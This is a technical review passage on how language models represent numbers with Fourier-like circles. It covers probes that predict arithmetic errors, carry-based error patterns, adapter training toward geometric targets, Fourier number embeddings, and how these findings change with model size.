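The probe can also fail when the model answers correctly, since it is less reliable at reading even correct results of multiplication and division. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the model represents these results less sinusoidally. A failed reading therefore doesn't prove that the model computed the result wrongly, and a successful reading doesn't guarantee a right answer, since Llama-3.1-8B can compute the correct sum and still give the wrong month.

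### Detecting errors just before the answer

Other researchers have trained probes to detect the errors themselves. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B IT, a Google model with about two billion weights, to add pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. The model prints one digit at a time, and it got the hundreds digit wrong in all but one of its 3,329 wrong answers. Sun and colleagues therefore looked at the activations at the equals sign, just before the model prints that digit.

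The probes were trained on 70% of a set of 800 sums, chosen to have equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and tested on the other 30%. One probe reads the digit from the activation's angle on a circle. In the last few layers, it identified the digit the model was about to print about 92% of the time, as accurately as a small neural network with far more parameters. Probes trained to find the correct digit did about as well, even though the model was wrong on half of the sums.

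These probes might themselves have learned to add the two numbers. Sun and colleagues argue against this because probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could find the correct answer only in much later layers. This makes it less likely that the probes do all the addition, but the later layers might contain partial sums that the probes can easily combine. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes refine "partial, noisy information" about the result.

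An error detector can compare the two readings and report an error if the printed digit differs from the correct one. A small network can also learn to predict errors directly. Most of the detectors were over 90% accurate, and the best reached about 95%. Similar detectors exceeded 90% on Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights.

The detectors also worked on word problems without further training. Sun and colleagues applied detectors trained on plain sums to 685 word-problem steps written as equations, and the detectors were about 85% accurate. When the model explained its steps in ordinary language, the best detector, trained on sums of three- to five-digit numbers, was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. These tasks therefore share some internal signs of error. But when the researchers asked the model to redo the 178 wrong steps that a detector had flagged, the model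 corrected at most 11.8% of them.

### Rare errors and false alarms

The 95% accuracy applies to a test set in which half the answers are wrong. Without this selection, Gemma 2 2B IT gets only 1.04% of these sums wrong. Suppose a detector recognizes 95% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones. On 10,000 ordinary sums, we would expect the following:

| | Answer wrong | Answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 495 |
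| Not flagged | 5 | 9,401 |

Only one in six flagged answers is wrong. A rule that never flags anything would be 98.96% accurate, which is better than the detector's 95%, but it would catch no errors. The detector is still useful because a flagged answer is about 16 times as likely to be wrong as an average one. But we can't tell from its accuracy on a balanced set how often its flags will be right in normal use.

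### A good forecast without the cause

A probe can also predict errors by recognizing difficult problems, even if it has no access to what goes wrong. For example, imagine a model that gets 100 of 1,000 sums wrong, mostly when a carry is needed:

| | Answer wrong | Answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Carry needed | 90 | 410 |
| No carry needed | 10 | 490 |

A probe that reads only whether the sum needs a carry would catch 90 of the 100 errors and have an AUC-ROC of 0.72. But it would give the same score to all 500 sums with a carry, including the 410 that the model gets right. The table also doesn't show that carrying causes the errors. Sums with a carry tend to be larger, and the model might be worse at large sums. In that case, changing the activations that the probe reads might not affect the answer.

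Sun and colleagues balanced their data by printed digit and included both right and wrong answers, but they did not match the sums for difficulty. Some of their detectors' accuracy may therefore come from recognizing hard sums.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates the two possibilities by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Across different questions, adding hidden states from early in the model's reasoning to question difficulty barely improved predictions of correctness, but the states still distinguished right from wrong answers to a single question. This method doesn't work for sums that a model answers immediately, because its state before answering a given sum is the same every time. Researchers would have to compare different sums with similar sizes and carries instead.

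Another important comparison is with the model's own output probabilities, which are much easier to obtain than a trained probe. In Llama 3 1B and OLMo 2 1B, Kadlčík and colleagues found that the model's answer tended to have a lower probability when it was wrong. The final activations determine these probabilities, so a probe on late layers could be measuring only the model's confidence. Sun and colleagues compared their probes with guessing but not with confidence, so it is unclear how much the probes add beyond that.

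Studies of other tasks suggest that the gain can be small. The following table gives the AUC-ROC of probes and of simpler predictors.

| Task | Probe | Simpler predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to shortcuts in physics questions | 0.760 | 0.727 (uncertainty of the output) |
| Code, DiffuCoder | 0.842 | 0.798 or 0.838 (two confidence scores) |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.677 | 0.703 (probability of the output) |
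| Reasoning, two model sizes | 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.78 (features of the text) |

The physics result comes from *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which found no statistically clear difference between the two predictors and recommends comparing them by default in probe studies. The code results come from *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026). In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the simpler predictor used only features such as sentence length and how often the model backtracks, and the probe's advantage was small but statistically reliable. None of these studies tested plain arithmetic. The probe's advantage could be larger there, because the right result may be easier to find in the activations.

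### Carry errors in long sums

Wen and colleagues attribute errors in long sums to a noisy estimate of the carry. They also trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B's final layer, using a balanced set for each. The probes identified the printed digit with 98.8% accuracy and the correct digit with 94.9%, but detected errors with only 82.4% accuracy. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that the model has no clear internal error signal, only a gradual transition between neighbouring digits. The type of probe could also contribute, because a linear probe can't directly check whether two digits are the same, whereas some of Sun and colleagues' detectors can.

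Wen and colleagues also used their account to correct errors. They checked each printed digit against the column sum and carry that their probes read, and replaced it if it was inconsistent. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. But replacing digits using a probe trained only to find the correct digit reached 89.1%, so the theory of carries added little practical benefit.

Larger models make errors in similar places. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits. Many errors were "close carry" errors, in which the model carried a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These columns have carry potentials between 0.9 and 1.1, where Wen and colleagues' formula predicts the most errors. The close carry errors were largely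 independent of one another. If each close carry fails with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them is right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 2% and ten close carries, this is 82%.

The match doesn't prove that these models estimate a continuous carry, because a model that looks only a few columns ahead would fail in similar places. The formula also can't explain errors in which the model misaligns the two numbers. These were the most common errors for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while errors on close carries were the most common for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5, whose tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

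### Multiplication errors that follow a different pattern

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether the carry account also works for multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit numbers to three-digit times four-digit numbers. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the best fit of Wen and colleagues' formula had an *R*² of −1.74, compared with 0.80 for addition. The negative value means the formula predicted the error rates less accurately than their average would have.

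Carries still matter, because accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose. But they can be much larger in multiplication than in a sum of three numbers, where the carry potential is always below 3. In long multiplication of 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 81 + 81 = 162, and the carry potential for the column to its left is 16.2 + 0.81 = 17.01. The test also assumes that the model adds up the same columns as a person doing long multiplication. If it uses another method, there is no reason to expect it to fail near these particular thresholds.

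Qwen3.5-2B's errors followed a different pattern. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one in 92.7% of 3,542 cases, compared with the 44.4% (four in nine) expected from random wrong digits. But in the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than the exact digit, and connect this with Fourier features. But a period-2 feature of the whole product would indicate only whether its last digit is odd or even. Whether the tens digit is odd or even depends on the product's remainder after division by 20. For example, 391 (the product of 23 and 17) and the wrong answer 371 both leave 11, while 381 leaves 1. The errors would therefore fit either a feature of period 20 or separate period-2 features for each digit. Bolton and colleagues did not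 examine activations, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The pattern is also a poor guide to how well a model multiplies:

| Model | Wrong tens digits that match in odd or even | Problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

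Qwen3.5-0.8B gets more problems right than Qwen3.5-2B, but its errors show the pattern much less clearly. Tokenization alone doesn't explain the differences between models, because Gemma also splits numbers into digits but doesn't show the pattern, and putting spaces between the digits for Llama did not produce it. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma may be too inaccurate to show it. But Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit.

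## Changing the internal structure to see whether behaviour follows

Researchers can also test the link between structure and accuracy by changing the structure during training. If a model makes mistakes because its circles are blurred, training it to form cleaner circles should make it more accurate, even if the training never uses the right answers. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this on the months questions, using the base-10 Fourier features that Feucht and colleagues had found in Llama-3.1-8B.

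### Training on circles instead of answers

Todd and colleagues asked the model about every combination of starting month and offset in which the month's number plus the offset was at most 96. The model got 36.3% of these 1,074 questions right. They then froze the model and trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, in the MLP of layer 4, using only the 210 questions with sums up to 24. The adapter had about 55,000 weights, compared with eight billion in the model.

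The training target was a pattern on eight planes in the activations at the last token in layer 18. Four planes were for the number of the starting month and four for the offset, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For "four months after June", the target on the period-5 circles is 72 degrees for the month (6) and 288 degrees for the offset (4), apart from a fixed rotation or reflection that matches each circle to the model's own. The loss for one plane is

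$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \frac{\lVert m_v - g_v\rVert^2}{r_0^2} + \lambda\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0} - \tau\right)^2.$$

Here *V* is the set of possible values of the month or offset, *m<sub>v</sub>* is the average position of all questions with the value *v*, and *g<sub>v</sub>* is the ideal position. Dividing by *r*<sub>0</sub>², the original variance of the averages, puts the planes on the same scale. The second term controls σ, the typical distance of a single question from its average, relative to its original value σ<sub>0</sub>. Without this term, training could squeeze all questions with the same value into a single point. The best settings made the circles 45% larger but set the target for scatter only 25% higher (τ = 1.25), so the scatter shrank relative to the circles and the points became more distinct.

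This loss doesn't depend on the model's output, and it has no target for the sum or the resulting month. For comparison, Todd and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers to the same 210 questions. The table gives accuracy by the size of the sum.

| Training | Sums 2–24 (trained) | 25–48 | 49–96 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% | 36.3% |
| On the circles | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 73.3% |
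| On answers, best adapter | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| On answers, same adapter as for the circles | 100% | 68.2% | 30.7% | 54.3% |
| On answers, all weights | 100% | 78.5% | 42.2% | 63.2% |

Training on the circles worked about as well overall as the best training on answers, and better for the largest sums. The overall difference of 1.4 points means little, because each method's score is its best from many settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36 instead, both methods scored 62.8%. The adapter trained on circles barely changed the model's scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

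Training on answers also made the base-10 circles for the sum cleaner, although that training did not target them. So in this model, the circles and the answers improved together, whichever one the researchers trained.

### How much of the gain needs circles

Several variations on the target show which parts of it matter.

| Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ideal circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 | 73.3% |
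| Period 2 only | 63.0% |
| The model's own average positions, pushed outward | 61.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| The month number and offset, by linear regression | 45.9% |
| No training | 36.3% |
| Ideal circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| Ideal circles with the numbers shuffled | 10.2% |

The last two rows show that the extra training helps only if it uses planes in which the model already represents the numbers and puts each number in the right place. Using a straight line instead of circles still gives about 65% of the full gain, so much of the improvement comes from making the month and offset easier to read in some form, and the circles add to that.

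The result for period 2 is the strangest, because these planes record only whether the month number and the offset are odd or even, which narrows the answer to six months at best. Sharper parity might help the model choose between neighbouring months, but the patching experiments favour the explanation that the training improved something outside the planes.

### Why transplanting the circles does not help

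Todd and colleagues tested whether the cleaner circles at layer 18 were enough to raise the original model's accuracy. They ran each question through both models and replaced the original model's position on the eight planes with the trained model's. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and patching random directions did about as well.

They then looked for the directions along which the two models' activations at layer 18 differed most. Patching the single most changed direction raised accuracy to 49.2%, patching 16 raised it to 68.9%, and patching 64 raised it to 73.0%, almost the trained model's score. With the adapter trained on answers, patching 16 directions gave 65.5%.

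The 16 directions seem to carry mainly the sum. When Todd and colleagues replaced each question's values along these directions with the average for all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5%. When they used the average for questions with the same offset, accuracy was 22.2%, which is worse than with no patch. The offset explained more of the variance in the changes than the sum did (64% compared with 44%), so choosing a variable by variance alone would have led to the wrong one.

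The training result and the failed patch are compatible because the adapter is in layer 4 and the loss is measured in layer 18, so every layer in between receives altered activations. A change in layer 4 that makes the month and offset clearer at layer 18 can also help the intermediate layers produce a cleaner sum, which the later layers depend on. The patch may also have failed because it came after the layer 18 MLP, which combines the month with the offset. By then, the model has largely finished using those inputs.

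The training experiment is therefore good evidence that optimizing these planes causes the model to answer better, but not that the planes' values at layer 18 cause the better answers. The patch counts against that second claim, though it covered only the planes for the month and the offset. The sum has its own Fourier planes, which also became cleaner and could overlap with the 16 directions. Patching into the original model also tests only whether the cleaner planes are sufficient to improve the answers. Testing whether they are necessary would require putting the original planes back into the trained model and seeing whether accuracy falls.

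These results also complicate the explanation of why the model gives wrong months. Feucht and colleagues' experiments suggested that the errors arise in the later layers, which convert the sum to a month. But after the patch in 16 directions, the original model's later layers produce the right month most of the time. Adapters trained on answers also got 95% to 100% of sums from 25 to 36 right in layers up to about 14, but hardly helped in later ones. Perhaps the original model represents the sum precisely enough to print it as a number but not to convert it reliably to a month. Or the trained models may have already started the conversion by layer 18. Each sum corresponds to only one month, so the average for a sum could also encode the month. Patching between questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 14 and 26, would help distinguish these explanations.

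### Counting characters to break lines

Todd and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text wrapped to a fixed width. To predict where each line ends, the model must track the number of characters since the last line break. At layer 5, Llama-3.1-8B represents this count on a roughly helical curve with a period of about 155 characters. The researchers trained one adapter on the text and another only on an ideal helix, both with lines of up to 150 characters, and tested them on lines of up to 300. The helix fit in the table is the share of variance (*R*²) that an ideal helix explains for counts from 20 to 150.

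| Training | Mean error in characters | Helix fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| On the text | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| On the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix produced the cleanest helix and nearly halved the error, but ordinary training reached a much lower error with a helix only slightly cleaner than the original. The gap in error between the two trained models came mostly from passages with few earlier lines to show the width. With five or more earlier lines, the gap was only about 0.4 characters.

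The patch also failed here, as moving the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original one reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. The other changes were spread across more directions than in the months task. At layer 5, patching the 64 most changed directions had no effect, and it took 1,024 of the 4,096 directions to recover 68% of the improvement from training on the helix.

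The controls suggest that the helix matters less than the circles do in the months task. Training towards an ideal helix in three random directions reduced the error to 10.6, almost half of the full gain, and training a linear probe to read the count reduced it to 7.9. Both controls probably helped because any loss that requires a readable count trains the early layers to count more accurately. The helix also makes less than one full turn in lines of up to 150 characters, so these lines can't show whether a repeating pattern helps the model.

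Ablation was a poor guide to where training would work. When Todd and colleagues removed the three directions along which the count varies most, the error on lines of 150 characters rose from 7.6 to 22.5, yet training an ideal helix in those directions barely helped (13.2). Training succeeded in directions they had found with probes, even though removing these had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. The training on the helix also lowered the model's scores on the general tests by about three points.

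### A readable last digit and longer numbers

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested whether better information about remainders helps a model add numbers longer than those in its training data. They trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. The first trained on ordinary text, while the second also received an embedding for each number, made of sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten, along with signals for the number's size and sign. Additional losses trained the second version's activations to record features such as the answer's length and the carries.

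The table compares the two versions. The probes read the activations just before the answer, and the digit counts refer to the numbers being added.

| | Ordinary training | With number features |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: is the sum odd or even? | 62.5% | 100% |
| Probe: last digit of the sum | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Probe: last two digits of the sum | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| Sums correct, up to 15 digits | 94.4% | 97.7% |
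| Sums correct, 16 or 17 digits | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| Sums correct, 18 or 19 digits | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The ordinary model got 94.4% of sums right within the training range even though the probe could barely read the last digit. This is unsurprising because the model prints long answers in pieces from left to right and doesn't need the last digit until the end. Adding the number features made the last digit easy to read, and the model did better on slightly longer numbers, but accuracy still fell to almost zero with three or four extra digits.

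The model's internal structure clearly improved without producing lasting generalization, but this result doesn't establish why the model fails. Barman and colleagues ran the probes only on numbers from 0 to 999, so the last digit may no longer be readable in the long sums that the model gets wrong. The model could also get the last digit right and still fail, because every digit has to be correct. The longest period in the extra embedding is 10<sup>12</sup>, so its circles determine only the last 12 digits before the decimal point, and the model has to get the leading digits of longer numbers from other signals. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't fully separate trouble representing long numbers from trouble applying the addition procedure.

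Barman and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on numbers with up to 20 digits and found that an "Abacus" scheme, which marks the column each digit belongs to, helped more with long numbers than similar number features did.

| Qwen3-0.6B | Up to 20 digits | 21 or 22 | 23 or 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Column positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

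Column positions show which digits line up but contain no information about remainders or carries. They led to slightly lower accuracy within the training range but more than three times the accuracy on the longest numbers. This model's difficulty with long numbers therefore seems to come more from misaligning digits than from lacking information about remainders.

The months experiment extended much further beyond its training range, from sums up to 24 to sums up to 96. But all those numbers fit into a single token and were common in Llama's pretraining text. The adapter had to improve features that already covered them, whereas adding longer numbers requires the model to repeat a procedure over more tokens than it did in training.

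### Circles supplied from the start

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, build circles into a model's input and output instead of training the model to form them. FoNE (Fourier Number Embedding) represents each number as one token, whatever its length, with a sine and a cosine for each digit. For 47, the angle is 252 degrees on the circle of period 10 and 169.2 degrees on the circle of period 100.

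To print a number, the model produces a pair of values for each digit. The decoder compares each pair with ten evenly spaced points on a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and picks the closest match. To output 47, the model must produce a pair at 144 degrees for the 4 and a pair at 252 degrees for the 7. The tens digit's angle in the output differs from its angle in the input because the input angle also depends on the units digit.

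Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights to add six-digit decimal numbers. With FoNE, a model with about 38 million weights reached 99% accuracy after training on 6,400 examples. Models that split numbers into digits or groups of digits needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. In the published version of *FoNE*, a model of this size also did better than a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and FoNE was the only method tested that solved every one of more than 100,000 test problems.

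This is strong evidence that the design helps a network learn arithmetic, though some of the gain may not come from the circles. FoNE also puts each number into a single token and predicts all the digits at once, with a separate loss for each. A fairer test of the circles would keep these features and change only how the digits are represented. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) describe one alternative in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, representing each number by the bits that computers use to store it. They report that small models learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly with this code, so good single-token arithmetic doesn't require sines and cosines. Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which gave GPT-2-small pretrained number embeddings, left a similar question open.

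FoNE also shows the difference between structure that helps learning and structure that determines the answer. A FoNE model has perfect input circles before training, when its other weights are random and its answers are wrong. The circles are the same after 3,200 examples, after 6,400, when accuracy reaches 99%, and after 51,200, when it reaches 100%. Training changes the computation that the other weights perform on the circles, so inspecting the embeddings couldn't tell us which of these models adds well.

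Patching the input circles of a FoNE model wouldn't show whether it adds by rotation either. The circles are the model's only source of information about the number, so changing them from 47 to 48 gives it a different problem. A correct change in the answer would show that the model can add 48, but not how. To find that out, researchers would have to examine the layers between input and output, as they do in ordinary language models.

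Zhou and colleagues tested FoNE on problems of the same length as those in training, so we can't infer from its perfect scores how it handles longer numbers. Barman and colleagues modelled their number features on FoNE, and these features improved accuracy mostly within the training range and just beyond it. But their models still read and printed numbers as ordinary text, so the experiment did not test FoNE itself.

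### Structure that suits one operation

How much circles help also depends on the operation. Kreitner and colleagues point out that addition can be done separately on each circle by adding the two angles. Multiplication has no such shortcut. In 47 × 36, for example, the tens digit depends on 4 × 6, on 7 × 3 and on the 4 carried from 7 × 6. These add up to 49, so the tens digit of the product, 1,692, is 9. Kreitner and colleagues prove that, if each circle has limited precision, a network has to combine information from several circles to find the position of a product, and that this amounts to multiplying two polynomials. A network can still learn to do this over a limited range, as FoNE's perfect scores on multiplication of numbers with up to four digits show, but the circles help less than they do in addition.

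Researchers can encourage Fourier structure in modular arithmetic models without choosing the frequencies. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani add a penalty to the training loss based on the absolute sizes of the Fourier components in the embeddings and output weights. This pushes most components to zero and leaves a few strong frequencies. Their models learned up to three times faster and without the long delay of grokking. That delay could come from slow formation of the circles or from slow removal of the memorized solution, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. The penalty might speed up either process, since memorizing individual sums probably requires many frequencies.

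Dalal and colleagues also found that models trained on both addition and subtraction use the same frequencies for both. When the tasks were addition and multiplication, their frequencies became mixed in the same embedding dimensions, which makes it harder to intervene on one task without affecting the other. Applying the penalty to different groups of dimensions separated the two tasks' frequencies.

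Structure learned for one task can even stop a network from generalizing on another. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues trained networks on one modular operation and reused their embeddings or transformer layers for another. Networks trained from scratch always learned modular addition, subtraction and multiplication. With some combinations of reused parts and new tasks, networks failed to generalize even when trained on 90% of all possible problems. One plausible reason is that multiplication modulo a prime needs the numbers in a different order around the circle. An embedding learned for addition would then have a few sharp frequencies but put the numbers in the wrong places for multiplication, much like the shuffled targets that reduced Llama's accuracy on months to 10.2%.

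## What happens to the link as models grow

Larger language models are usually better at arithmetic than smaller ones from the same family. If Fourier structure explained the improvement, the structure would have to get cleaner with size, or later layers would have to use it more. To test this, researchers would need to measure how clean the structure is, how much the answers change when they alter it, and how many answers are right, all on the same set of models, which should differ in little besides size. A search of arXiv, where most papers in this field first appear, found no study that makes all three measurements across one family of pretrained models.

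*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) comes closest to covering all three measurements. It uses distributed alignment search to show that a model's answers depend on a single direction that encodes an ordering of the tokens, and it counts Fourier frequencies in the residual stream for modular addition. But it applies the causal search and the Fourier count to different tasks, so the results don't show whether larger models rely more on Fourier features. The other evidence covers only one or two of the measurements.

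### Remainder probes from 124 million to 671 billion weights

Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the number embeddings of eight pretrained models. The table gives κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. Negative values mean the probe did slightly worse than guessing.

| Model | Weights | Modulo 10 | Modulo 4 | Modulo 3 | Modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 99.9 | 64.5 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
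| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 99.8 | 95.7 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 99.4 | 77.6 | −10.4 | −12.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 99.9 | 98.8 | 73.7 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 100.0 | 84.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 100.0 | 82.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

The last digit is as easy to read from GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, as from DeepSeek-V3, which has about 5,400 times as many. The remainders modulo 2 and 5 can also be read almost perfectly from every model. At least by this measure, the best-known Fourier features therefore had almost no room to improve in models larger than GPT-2.

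The remainder modulo 3 becomes more readable from the smallest Llama model to the largest. Fu and colleagues say that such remainders become decodable "as scale grows or by newer models", but size alone seems not to be enough, judging by the table. GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many weights as GPT-2, yet the probe stays at chance on both. The probe does far better on Mamba-2.8B than on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is more than twice as large. It is also unclear whether this remainder matters for addition, since Feucht and colleagues found no reliable signal for the sum in Llama-3.1-8B at period 3 or any multiple of 3.

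Fu and colleagues also probed the middle layers of seven of these models on numbers up to 999,999. For the remainder modulo 1,000, the probe's κ was 98.1 in GPT-2 and 92.1 in Llama 3 8B. Yet GPT-2 did no better than guessing on Engels and colleagues' questions about months, while Llama 3 8B got nearly all of them right. The models' tokenizers split long numbers in different places, which may make the remainder easier to probe in GPT-2. Even so, κ would be a poor way to rank the models by how well they calculate.

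Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied how four models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in several contexts, such as counting, comparing and adding. The models were BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 with further training on mathematics. After shifting, rotating and rescaling the representations from different contexts to match, they found an average mismatch of about 0.010 in all the models, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. So the relative arrangement of small numbers is stable across contexts in both the small and large models. But the models also differ in training objective and data, and nine numbers don't complete one cycle of period 10, so the comparison can't show how size affects the circle for the last digit.

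### A necessary feature that explains little of the improvement

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested the same three Llama models that Fu and colleagues probed. They gave each model 2,520 multiplication problems with answers below 1,000, written in symbols, as Python code or as word problems. The next table compares their results with κ for the last digit.

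| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ for the last digit | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Correct in symbols | 21.0% | 65.0% | 75.4% |
| Correct in code | 73.3% | 90.3% | 96.9% |
| Correct in word problems | 48.2% | 49.0% | 65.3% |

Suppose that a model multiplies correctly only if it identifies the digits of the two numbers and then combines them properly. If *s* is the chance that it identifies the digits and *c* the chance that it then combines them properly, its accuracy is

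$$A = s \times c.$$

If *s* is 0.998 in the smallest model and 1 in the largest, in line with the probe scores, raising *s* to 1 in the smallest model would increase its accuracy in symbols from 21.0% to 21.04%. Nearly all of the 54-point gap between the two models must then come from *c*. But if an ablation reduced *s* to zero, accuracy would fall to zero in all three models, so the digit features would be necessary in every model even though they explain almost none of the difference in accuracy between models.

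The same problem arises with any measure on which every model scores close to the maximum. A correlation requires variation, and the small differences that remain may be mostly noise from the probe. An ablation avoids the problem because the experimenter creates the variation.

Llama-3.2-1B gets 21.0% of the problems right when they are written in symbols and 73.3% when they are written in code. The structure of its embeddings can't explain that difference, because the model uses the same embedding for 17 in both.

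Probes for the answer have more room to improve than probes for the inputs. In a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on addition, Barman and colleagues could read the last digit of each input at the position just before the answer, but could barely read the last digit of the sum. Naganna and colleagues trained probes to read the whole answer to problems written in symbols, and their best accuracy rose from 73.3% in the 1B model to 89.1% in the 3B and 92.4% in the 8B. For each model, they used only problems it solved, so the increase doesn't simply reflect a larger share of right answers. But larger models have longer activation vectors, which can make probing easier, and the probe for the 1B model had fewer training examples.

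### Arithmetic neurons in three sizes of Llama

Naganna and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind these answers, building on the "bag of heuristics" account of Nikankin and colleagues. For each operation and format, they used 100 solved problems to rank neurons by their effect on the answer and another 100 to test the result. They then selected neurons that ranked high in symbols, code and word problems alike.

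In the keep-only test, they set all other neurons in the later MLPs to their average activations. In the knockout test, they did this only to the selected neurons. They measured the effect on *nl*, the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{nl_{\text{circuit}} - nl_{\text{bad}}}{nl_{\text{good}} - nl_{\text{bad}}}.$$

Here "good" is the intact model, "bad" is the model with every attention head and MLP neuron set to its average, and "circuit" is the model under test. A faithfulness of 1 means that the change did not reduce performance on this measure.

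In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons nearly restored the intact model's performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them quickly lowered it. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. The two smaller models showed the same pattern, but the paper presents their results only as curves and doesn't give a number for how strongly each model depends on the selected neurons. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of mechanism exists at all three sizes, but it doesn't establish whether larger models depend on it more. It also excludes the problems each model got wrong, which for Llama-3.2-1B include 79% of the multiplication problems written in symbols.

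Naganna and colleagues labeled each selected neuron with the rule or rules it seems to follow, such as "the result leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5". The table covers the neurons for addition. Its two middle rows give shares of all labels for problems written in symbols, calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons shared by the three formats | 332 | 661 | 784 |
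| Labels that concern the result | 56% | 76% | 79% |
| Labels that concern a remainder | 32% | 28% | 28% |
| Neurons with the same labels in all formats | 36.0% | 44.3% | 53.9% |

Remainder rules are the closest thing in this study to Fourier features. Their share hardly changes with model size, although Kadlčík and colleagues found that Llama 3 models made addition errors much less often at 8B parameters than at 1B.

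The larger share of result rules may reflect how early each model forms its answer. The answer probe first exceeds 50% accuracy at layer 14 in the 1B model, with one layer left, and at layer 19 in the 8B model, with twelve left. More of the smaller model's neurons may therefore act before the result is available. The extra layers could help larger models output the result more reliably, but Naganna and colleagues did not test this.

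The researchers tested why a model may solve a problem in code but fail it in symbols. In Llama-3-8B, copying the selected neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of different circuits. But many of these neurons are in layers where the answer is already readable, so the copied activations may simply contain the finished answer, and the original fault could be in an earlier layer.

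### Different circuits that do the same work

Comparing models of different sizes by checking whether their circuits look alike can mislead. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show why this can happen even within one model. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights on a copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D" and some other text, the model sees "A B C" again and has to output "D".

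Researchers used an automated method to find the circuit of connections each model needs, and repeated the search with common and rare tokens. The 75 circuits looked different for different kinds of token. But connections found with one kind also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million weights, a core set of connections shared by most kinds recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. Finding different circuits in a small and a large model is therefore weak evidence that the models use different algorithms, unless researchers also test what the circuits do.

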